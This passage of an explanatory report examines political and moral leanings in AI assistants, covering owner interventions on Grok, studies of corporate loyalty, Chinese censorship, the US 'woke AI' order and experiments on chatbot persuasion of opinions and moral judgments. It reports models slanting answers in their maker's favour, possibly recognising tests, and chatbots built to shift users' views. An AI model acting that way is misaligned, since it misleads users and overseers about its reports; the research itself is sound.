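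An owner who wants a different lean therefore has to add it afterwards, and Liu and colleagues' experiment showed that tuning works best on the questions it covers. Musk can order a new answer about the threat to civilisation overnight, but he will never see most of what Grok tells people. In the Post's test, Grok gave a one-sided answer about transgender rights that matched Musk's public stance, which The Decoder takes as a sign that someone intervened on that topic.

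If owners mostly work this way, a branded assistant will give its owner's views on his favourite subjects and answer much like its rivals on the rest. An owner with strong views about birth rates, for example, may never check what the assistant tells a bride about her parents. The resemblance need not be complete, since Kirgis found xAI's models closer than most to the average American's moral ratings. A company willing to collect conservative answers to thousands of varied questions could probably shift a model much further than Gab has.

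### Do models reflect their makers?

A maker's outlook can also reach a model without anyone editing particular answers. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, Dolan (2026) describes a study in which Maarten Buyl, Tijl De Bie and colleagues asked 19 models, in six languages, to describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850. Each model then rated how favourably its own description portrayed the person. This method avoids some of the problems with quizzes because it doesn't ask the models for their opinions.

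Western models generally wrote more favourably about people associated with human rights and inclusivity, and Chinese models about people associated with state stability and economic control. Among American models, Gemini favoured progressive values and environmentalism, while Grok tended towards conservative nationalism. The Gemini result can be consistent with the Post's test, in which a later version presented both sides of nearly every issue, because an assistant can set out both sides of an argument and still write more warmly about one side's politicians.

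De Bie says the models' leanings match the views people commonly attribute to their creators, though the effects may be small in isolation. The match doesn't show that anyone intended it. The language of the question also changed the results, so some of the difference between countries probably comes from the models' training text.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether AI models favour the companies that make them, a bias those companies have an obvious reason to want. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and had 21 of those companies' models discuss them, using 25 prompts. Other language models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how favourable they were to the company in the story.

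A simple average would be misleading because some models give every company higher scores and some companies have worse scandals. Suppose xAI's models average 3.4 on stories about xAI and 3.0 on stories about other companies, while other companies' models average 2.8 and 3.0 on the same stories. xAI's models score xAI 0.4 points higher than other companies, while the other models score it 0.2 points lower, so the bias is 0.6 points. On the researchers' partiality scale, where 1 is the largest possible bias, this is 0.15, about what they found for xAI.

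| Maker | Partiality | Equivalent on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.59 points |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.33 points |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.19 points |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.14 points |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | 0.02 points |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.01 points |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.04 points |

Chance could explain the last three results but not the first four. In one answer, Grok 4.3 discussed a report that Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. It called this a "transient reasoning quirk" and counted xAI's response in the company's favour.

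Finke and Casper couldn't tell why some companies' models had this bias. A company might train for it or cause it by accident, for instance by training on its employees' writing. A model might also develop it on its own. The newest model from each of the four companies was the least partial of those tested, which could mean the companies are fixing the problem or that newer models are better at recognising tests.

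Favouring a company is different from favouring a party. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both leaned left in the Post's test, yet each company's models were more favourable to their own maker. The two biases are harder to separate at xAI because Musk is a political figure. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, about a change to Grok's hidden instructions. The change targeted sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

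### How China presses its companies

Companies in China have to satisfy the state as well as their owners. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each.

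When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Training text could explain part of the gap, since decades of censorship have removed many topics from the Chinese internet. But switching between Chinese and English made much less difference than switching between Chinese and American models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against a general difference in quality as the cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, dates from before the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove regulation caused the refusals, though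 it is the most likely explanation.

This kind of pressure divides assistants by country. Someone in China who switches from DeepSeek to Ernie Bot will find many of the same gaps, so choosing a different domestic assistant does little to avoid the state's politics.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has applied pressure as a customer. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty, and the second is ideological neutrality, which means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

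The neutrality principle is narrower than the order's title suggests. Developers must not *intentionally* build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asked for them or can easily see them. Companies can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as a model's hidden instructions. On a plain reading, a left lean that a model picked up from Reddit by accident doesn't break the ban, but an owner's undisclosed overnight correction might.

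Under Trump's executive order, a company that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem must pay the cost of removing its model. The order also describes the government as reluctant to regulate AI in the private market. But at the signing, Trump urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

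Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), telling agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every seller for its acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for hidden instructions and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

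Neither the order nor Vought's memo sets a threshold for acceptable political lean. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, first proposed something stricter. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, repeated the ban on intentional partisan judgments but left out the exception for judgments that users request or can see. The government could test models with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. The draft also barred AI systems from refusing government requests because of their makers' policies. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the proposal followed the government's public break with Anthropic.

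GSA published a revised draft on 17 June, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). It published a much milder final version around the end of September. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the final version drops the ban on partisan judgments. Companies must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first. GSA also capped the removal costs a company might owe at 25% of the affected order. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

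The clause took effect on 19 October. A day later, the Pentagon took the opposite approach and issued contract templates that include the original two principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the order is mandatory, although buyers can adapt the wording. Contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written complaint about an AI system's answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

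So far the order has had little visible effect on the assistants the public uses. Brookings found no rightward shift in mainstream chatbots a few months after the signing, and most models still leaned left in the Post's test almost a year after it. The October contract terms are too recent to have changed much.

### Who decides what is neutral?

A good argument for the order is that the federal government serves people of every political view, so its staff shouldn't unknowingly rely on a tool that favours one side. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection against answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and a model's answer that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a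 nuclear apocalypse. Most people in either party would probably reject that moral verdict.

The measured lean of current models also supports the government's concern. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has criticised the rules, agrees that governments should check models for bias.

The objection is that a government can't test for neutrality without deciding what is neutral, and it may decide in its own favour. The order's account of harmful ideology lists "transgenderism", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" but no conservative idea. If a civil servant asked an AI model whether unconscious bias affects hiring, a fair answer would describe the evidence on both sides, but an official who already regards the concept as dogma could count that answer as a violation. A later administration could keep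 the same contract language and write a different list of harmful ideas.

McSherry worries that officials could use "ideological content" to mean views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that even the milder duty to be accurate and objective leaves officials some room to coerce a company, though less than the drafts did. De Bie goes further, arguing that nobody can define neutrality, and would rather have governments prevent AI monopolies and protect a "freedom of AI" modelled on freedom of the press.

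The objection is much stronger against secret tests than against disclosure. When a company publishes its instructions and test results, critics in both parties can check them. Officials could use a secret test for ideological content to punish answers they dislike, and the threat alone could make a company change its model. Publishing the test questions would remove much of that danger, although companies could then tune their models to pass.

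### Separate products or one for everyone

Whether pressure favours separate assistants depends largely on who chooses the assistant and for how many people. The model of newspaper readers gives a simple illustration. Suppose half of a company's staff have political positions of −0.4 and half +0.4, and each person's dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from the assistant. An assistant at position $z$ then produces an average dissatisfaction of

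$$\frac{(z-0.4)^2 + (z+0.4)^2}{2} = z^2 + 0.16$$

If the company buys one assistant for everybody, it does best with $z = 0$. An assistant at +0.4 suits half the staff perfectly but doubles the average squared distance from employees' values, from 0.16 to 0.32. If employees can choose between assistants at −0.4 and +0.4, the average falls to zero. Large employers that buy a single assistant therefore have a reason to prefer one in the middle, and developers that want their business have a reason to offer it. Complaints strengthen the incentive, since an employer is more likely to hear about an assistant that insults half the staff than about one that is slightly bland.

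Owners with a political audience have the opposite incentive. Gab and Truth Social already have conservative users, and a chatbot gives those users another reason to stay.

Schools could press for a lean in either direction, because they serve local families. In a district where 80% of parents are at +0.4 and 20% at −0.4, the position that minimises average dissatisfaction is +0.24, and with the opposite mix it is −0.24. If school boards or state governments wrote their own tests of neutrality, developers might sell different versions in conservative and liberal places.

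The federal government buys for the whole country, which favours a single product, and the party in power changes. A company that tunes its model to please one president risks losing contracts under the next, so a balanced model is the safer investment. If federal officials did insist on their own side's views, every seller would face the same demand. Assistants would then become more partisan in the same direction, rather than splitting between political camps.

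Companies can also limit the reach of government pressure. Westwood and colleagues found that a short hidden instruction made models' answers look more neutral, and under GSA's March draft, models would have been tested as configured for government users. A developer could therefore sell agencies a cautious version and leave its public app unchanged. The bride would notice no difference, because she would be using the public app and because neither of the order's principles bears much on whether she owes her parents a religious ceremony.

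## What would partisan assistants do to public moral discussion?

Chatbots that argue for one side can change people's political opinions, and chatbots that argue from one moral theory can change people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. Nobody has measured what partisan assistants do to public discussion as a whole. Critics predict that separate assistants would give each political camp its own reasons, or that one dominant assistant would move everyone in the same direction. Others expect assistants to help opponents find common ground. Researchers have tested parts of each prediction, mostly in short conversations they arranged themselves.

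### Influence on political opinions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats discuss politics with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a third group talked to a neutral version. The researchers didn't tell the participants that the model might be biased.

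In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two obscure topics, discussed them with the model and then gave their opinions again. One possible topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to end than an ordinary marriage and has mostly conservative support. Compared with the neutral model, the liberal model reduced support for conservative ideas among members of both parties, and the conservative model reduced their support for liberal ones. Models that matched a participant's politics had less consistent effects. The conservative model didn't significantly increase Republicans' support for conservative ideas, perhaps because they already supported them.

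In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing money between four services, and the model commented on their plans. The table shows how each service's average share of the budget changed, in percentage points, when the model's politics opposed the participant's.

| Participants and model | Public safety | Veterans | Education | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative model | +3.0 | +5.5 | −5.7 | −2.7 |
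| Republicans, liberal model | −6.6 | −1.8 | +5.0 | +3.4 |

Chance could easily explain the Republicans' cut to veterans' services, but not the other changes. About 54% of participants who used a biased model recognised the bias, yet it seemed to influence them as much as the rest. The bias had somewhat less effect on people who said they knew more about AI than most, but only in a few comparisons. This is weak evidence that teaching people about AI would protect them, since people who know about AI may also differ from others in many other ways.

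A model with a political lean doesn't necessarily argue for it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,523 Americans that separated a model's lean from whether it was told to argue for a side. Participants talked to a model for three minutes about a proposal on gun control, immigration, policing or taxes, and then supported or opposed it. The researchers chose models whose earlier answers on that topic had leaned left or right. They told some models to argue for one side and let the others discuss the proposal naturally.

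Models instructed to argue for a side moved people towards it by 10.6 percentage points more than models without such instructions. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the results rule out an effect as large as the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. If that holds for moral advice, an assistant that merely gives family loyalty too little weight may persuade few people, while one that argues for the bride's independence could persuade many.

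The evidence on chatbots' unprompted political lean is mixed, though. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of history shifted readers' opinions, even when the questions were neutral and the facts were correct. People may hold weaker views about historical events than about gun control, so a summary could influence them more easily.

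The largest study of AI persuasion tested models that were instructed to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when given a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to use facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

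Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values, was less persuasive than the basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. An assistant therefore doesn't need to know a user's values to change their mind, and appealing to a group's values may be a poor way to persuade its members, though it could still be a good way to attract users.

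These effects fade, but not completely. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters in written conversations. The human competitors included four world debating champions.

### Influence on moral judgments

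*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports one of the first experiments on a chatbot's moral advice. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. The researchers then gave Americans a dilemma of this kind along with one of ChatGPT's answers.

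In one dilemma, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people normally reject this, but whether most participants accepted it depended on which advice they had read. The advice had about as much influence when the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT as when they attributed it to a moral adviser. Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, so many of them seem to have underestimated its influence.

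Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice. They planned this restriction in advance, but it probably makes the advice look more influential than it would be among people who skim it. A larger group of studies also found, with some exceptions, that AI advice influences decisions. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found that ChatGPT's advice affected the decisions of 1,925 participants about as much as expert advice did. It had less influence on decisions that rested on negative emotions, which could matter in a bitter family quarrel.

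*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations and whether their effects lasted. The researchers built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome, and the other from utilitarianism. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each person relied on moral rules and how much on outcomes.

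Each chatbot strengthened the way of thinking it argued for. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their reliance on rules and by 0.98 in their reliance on outcomes. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained. However, participants saw the same dilemmas each time, and some may have remembered their previous answers.

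In the second study, 274 Americans judged the dilemmas either alone or with one of the chatbots, and then rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt. The chatbots never discussed these policies. Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot, by making people rely more on rules, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect.

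This is the closest evidence that moral advice can change political opinions, but the change didn't favour one party. The deontological chatbot reduced support for abortion rights and gun restrictions, which Democrats tend to favour, and for the death penalty, which Republicans tend to favour. The researchers suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules become warier of any new policy. Their estimates assume that the shift in moral thinking caused the shift in policy views, which they couldn't test by random assignment.

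In a smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a chatbot to try to make people stricter or more lenient about particular acts. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 on a nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below 5. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7.

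These results are less secure because the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. The comparison ratings, from conversations that avoided morality, started close to the middle and so had less room to move towards it. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this explanation, but a study that pushed people away from the middle would be more convincing and closer to what critics fear from partisan assistants.

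### What shared moral discussion requires

People argue partly to change each other's minds, so changing someone's mind doesn't by itself damage public discussion. Whether an assistant does harm depends on what the discussion is supposed to achieve. The American philosopher John Rawls gave an influential answer in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free people will always disagree about religion and the good life, so they need a way to justify laws to those who don't share their beliefs.

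Rawls argued that when citizens debate the constitution or basic justice, they should offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He called this public reason. A Christian may cite the parable of the Good Samaritan to support helping the poor, but should also be ready to give a reason that an atheist could accept.

Rawls's idea of public reason doesn't apply to private life, so the bride's parents may appeal to their faith, and an assistant may help them do so. The problem would arise if the family argued about the law, for instance about whether the state should recognise only religious marriages. If each side's assistant had given it only reasons from its own group, neither side could justify its position to the other.

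The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks Rawls asks for too much agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), Mouffe argues that every political consensus excludes somebody, and that calling it reasonable only hides the exclusion. In Mouffe's view, people who see no real choice between parties lose interest in politics or turn to extremists. A healthy democracy therefore needs open conflict between adversaries who want to defeat each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. The danger is that they stop accepting that right and become enemies.

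Mouffe would therefore object less to a conservative assistant and a progressive one that argued fiercely, as long as neither treated the other side's voters as enemies. She would worry more about a single assistant that presented one moral outlook as common sense. Rawls's theory gives more reason to worry about separate assistants, because their users might lose the habit of looking for reasons that opponents could accept.

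Both theories still require people to accept their opponents as legitimate participants, and arguing with opponents requires some understanding of their position. Few experiments on AI persuasion measure this acceptance or understanding. Most measure how far opinions move, but people's opinions can move apart while they still understand and respect one another.

### How sorting changes the result

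The effect of an assistant on a divided public depends on who uses it. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a proposal, and that a partisan assistant moves its users' support by 10 points towards its own side. This is roughly the effect that Aldahoul and colleagues found when they told models to argue. If a share $s$ of each party uses its own side's assistant and everyone else uses the opposing one, an influence of $e$ points widens the gap between the parties by

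$$2e(2s-1)$$

The table compares separate assistants with a single one that leans left and a single one that brings each party closer to the other.

| Assistants | Democratic support | Republican support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Two, with 60% of each party using its own side's | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Two, with 90% of each party using its own side's | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
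| One that leans left | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| One that moves each party 5 points towards the other | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Heseltine and colleagues' choice experiment implies roughly a 60–40 split. At that split, most of the influence cancels out because many people hear from the other side's assistant, and the gap grows by only 4 points. If about 40% of the influence remained after a month, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the lasting increase would be less than 2 points. It could be close to zero if the assistants leaned to one side without arguing for it.

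Repeated conversations could have a larger effect than a single one, because people return to the same assistant for months or years. The influence might build up, or people might get used to an assistant's lean and discount it. Nobody has followed users long enough to find out.

### Separate reasons for each camp

Critics of segmentation worry that it could divide people's moral reasons as well as their opinions. Suppose the bride's assistant talks only about autonomy and consent, and her parents' assistant talks only about duty and sacrifice. When the bride and her parents discuss the wedding, each side may have a polished case that the other finds irrelevant. Across a country, the same process could leave liberals and conservatives unable to follow each other's moral arguments.

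Fisher and colleagues found something like these separate vocabularies in their budget task. The liberal and conservative models used similar persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority. But the conservative model talked more about security, for example by mentioning citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal model talked more about fairness and equality. The researchers had told the models to be partisan, however, and they didn't check whether participants later used the same language with other people.

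Assistants on people's own side can also persuade them. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* describes an experiment during the 2024 US presidential campaign in which bots that favoured a participant's preferred candidate strengthened that preference. Bots for the other candidate moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, people moved more when a model argued for their party than when it argued against it. The researchers had predicted no such difference, so the result needs repeating.

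If people choose assistants that agree with them and also trust those assistants more, dividing assistants along political lines would push the camps further apart. Research on older media gives some reason to doubt that this would happen on a large scale. Gentzkow and Shapiro found in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011) that liberals and conservatives read many of the same news sites. Their online news was much less politically segregated than their contacts with neighbours, colleagues and relatives.

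Showing people less content they agree with does not necessarily make them less partisan. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut such content by about a third in the feeds of more than 23,000 users during the 2020 US election. They found no measurable effect on users' dislike of the other party or on how extreme their views were.

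Partisan media can still influence the people who rely on them. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News persuaded 3–8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Broockman and Kalla later paid regular Fox viewers to watch CNN instead for a month, and the switch changed some of their factual beliefs and political attitudes. The effects seem real but modest, and they depend on whether people would otherwise have heard the other side.

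A partisan assistant could be worse than a partisan newspaper because usually only the user sees what it writes, while anyone can read a newspaper and answer its arguments. If an assistant tells thousands of parents that daughters who marry without a religious ceremony are selfish, the daughters may never learn why their parents suddenly sound so sure. But an assistant could also be better than a newspaper, because a daughter can ask hers to explain her parents' view.

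So far, people rarely use assistants for political argument. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified 4.3 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Users mostly wanted information or help with drafting or documents, and only a small minority of the political conversations included an opinion. The conversations came from public collections, so they may not represent all users. The count also excludes private moral questions like the bride's, because Zu defined politics as matters of public power and government.

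Zu found that after the Associated Press called the 2024 election for Trump, American users who discussed politics with assistants expressed more opinions, more emotion and more extreme views, while users elsewhere showed no similar change. Partisan assistants might therefore have the most influence when the public is most divided. But Zu did not study how the assistants' answers affected users.

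The best 2026 field data on ChatGPT's answers suggest that they differ little between users of different parties. In CITP's study of real accounts, ChatGPT's memory of users moved its answers about elections only slightly towards their own party. The researchers haven't reported whether these small differences changed anyone's views or made it harder for people with different politics to talk to each other.

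### One outlook for everyone

A single popular assistant would avoid separate vocabularies but could make moral opinion more uniform. Families, churches and friends normally give people different advice, and a mistake by one source doesn't reach everyone. If everyone consulted the same assistant, a slight bias towards individual choice could push many close decisions the same way. Each family would see only its own advice, so none would notice the pattern.

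Having several companies build assistants may not prevent this. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama or DeepSeek. Most participants discussed policy proposals, from tax reform to rules for chatbots, while a comparison group discussed travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and the changes were very similar whichever model they talked to.

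This seems to conflict with Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that models had no effect when they weren't instructed to argue. But the conversations in Hewitt and colleagues' study lasted about ten minutes instead of three, and many of the proposals were technical, such as introducing ranked-choice voting. Participants also answered on an 11-point scale, which can register smaller changes than a choice between support and opposition. Both studies suggest that it makes little difference which ordinary model people talk to.

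Similar influence isn't necessarily bad. Hewitt and colleagues compared people's changes in opinion after talking to AI with those from deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. On average, the changes tended to go in the same direction. Some of the uniformity may therefore come from people learning the same relevant facts. Most people would welcome that kind of uniformity on tax policy, but it is harder to welcome on moral questions that have no agreed answer.

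A company can also change its assistant's moral outlook for all its users at once, perhaps without intending to. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. The paper warns of a feedback loop in which a model learns a moral leaning from people's writing and reinforces it through its advice. Two dilemmas are too few to show a general change. But Teng and colleagues estimate that about 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a slight change would reach many people.

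Uniformity can spread through writing as well as advice. In *Co-writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues gave people an AI writing assistant that favoured one side of a debate about social media. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser found that writers who received ideas from AI produced short stories more like one another's. Neither study shows that a society's moral views are converging, but they show how it could happen, especially since drafting is one of the main political uses that Zu found.

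A dominant assistant with a visible lean could also lose the trust of people on the other side. ChatGPT became less persuasive in the experiment where researchers told people it was biased against their party, which is some evidence for this. If the assistant leaned left, distrust would limit its influence on conservatives, but it would also remove a source of information that both parties had accepted. If many conservatives then moved to a conservative rival, the dominant assistant's lean would have led people to use separate assistants. This is a forecast, and current users haven't clearly behaved this way. Most leading assistants lean left, yet people in both parties use them.

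### Assistants that bring opponents closer

Arguing with an AI can make people's political views less extreme. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments in which 1,035 people talked to chatbots that argued against their most polarised political views. Participants' positions became more moderate in both experiments. A partisan assistant that defended its users' existing views would do the reverse.

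Contact with AI may also improve people's feelings about their opponents. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues report this effect in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a series of studies that included an experiment over time. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that represented a party but acted against expectations, either by disagreeing with participants from their own party or by agreeing with participants from the opposing one. Since partisans tend to misjudge their opponents' morals, an assistant could do some good just by describing those opponents accurately.

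*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared an AI that kept trying to win a debate with one that looked for common ground, and reports that the effect on people's attitudes towards the other side depended on how the dialogue was designed. All of these chatbots had a special task, so the results show what an assistant could do if a company built it for that purpose, but not whether ordinary assistants already bring people together.

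Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helps a group write a joint statement. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can produce agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), after experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

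Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views often moved closer together during the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the comparison doesn't show that AI outperforms professional mediators.

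The machine's statements gave weight to minority objections while respecting the majority's position. Rawls's theory partly supports this, because members have to find wording that people with different beliefs can accept. But a group can endorse a statement for bad reasons, or because its wording is so vague that people interpret it differently. Mouffe's readers might object that an agreed statement hides a conflict the group ought to debate openly. The bride and her parents could sign a statement that the wedding should "honour both families" and still disagree about who will conduct it.

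Ordinary conversations with assistants haven't had the same unifying effect. In the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used for comparison, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After conversations with AI, it widened by only 0.03 points. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the group that discussed travel. Deliberative polls may narrow the gap because they take much longer than a chat and bring people face to face with those who disagree with them. The Habermas Machine also uses other people's actual opinions, while an ordinary assistant has only its user's.

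Observational evidence from Reddit suggests that disagreement and hostility can change in opposite directions. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbu Durai and colleagues analysed millions of comments in the site's largest political forum around the release of ChatGPT and report that positions became more polarised while emotions became milder. ChatGPT came out three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections, so its effect is hard to separate from the usual change in mood after a campaign. If the finding is right, Mouffe might count it as an improvement because people disagreed more but with less anger. A follower of Rawls would first want to know whether people's reasons still made sense to the other side.

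## Can a moral assistant avoid taking a political side?

A moral assistant can't be neutral between all moral views, because its developer must decide which moral questions are open, which is itself a moral judgment. It can come much closer to neutrality between two political parties, especially on family questions that hardly divide them. Developers can attempt this in five main ways. Each would lead the assistant to give the bride a different answer, and each has a drawback.

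### Why complete neutrality is impossible

The obvious plan is for an assistant to give verdicts on settled moral questions and present both sides of open ones, and OpenAI has roughly followed it. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to describe, without taking a stance, the laws, norms and cultural views that bear on whether euthanasia should be legal, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

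Slavery was the most divisive political question in the United States in 1850, though hardly anyone today would object to a verdict against it. A developer with the same plan back then would have had to decide whether to treat it as an open question. No neutral method could have settled that, because abolitionists denied that slavery had a second legitimate side. Some people now feel the same way about euthanasia or abortion, and think an assistant makes a moral mistake by setting out both sides. OpenAI conceded that its neutrality might be controversial for this reason.

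*AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, calls OpenAI's Model Spec "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral". The post's examples include the bans on praising violent extremism and demeaning protected groups. Most people would support those bans, but they still rule out some political views.

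*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives several other reasons why an AI model can't be politically neutral. An assistant that expresses moderate views is still taking a political position. Silence helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Because a model's answers vary by chance, even one that is balanced on average can give a particular user a one-sided answer.

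These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but an assistant can avoid partisanship without it. Democrats and Republicans both condemn slavery, so an assistant that condemns it doesn't side with either party. Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they suggest ways to approximate it. Assistants can differ widely in how neutral their answers are, as Gemini and GPT-5.5 did in The Washington Post's test.

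### Five answers for the bride

The table shows what the bride might hear under each of the five options when she asks whether she owes her parents a religious ceremony.

| Option | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Declining to give a verdict | "Only you can decide this. Would it help to talk through what matters to you?" |
| Presenting several sides | "Some people would say the marriage is yours to celebrate as you like. Others would say that a wedding joins two families, and that one day is a small thing to give." |
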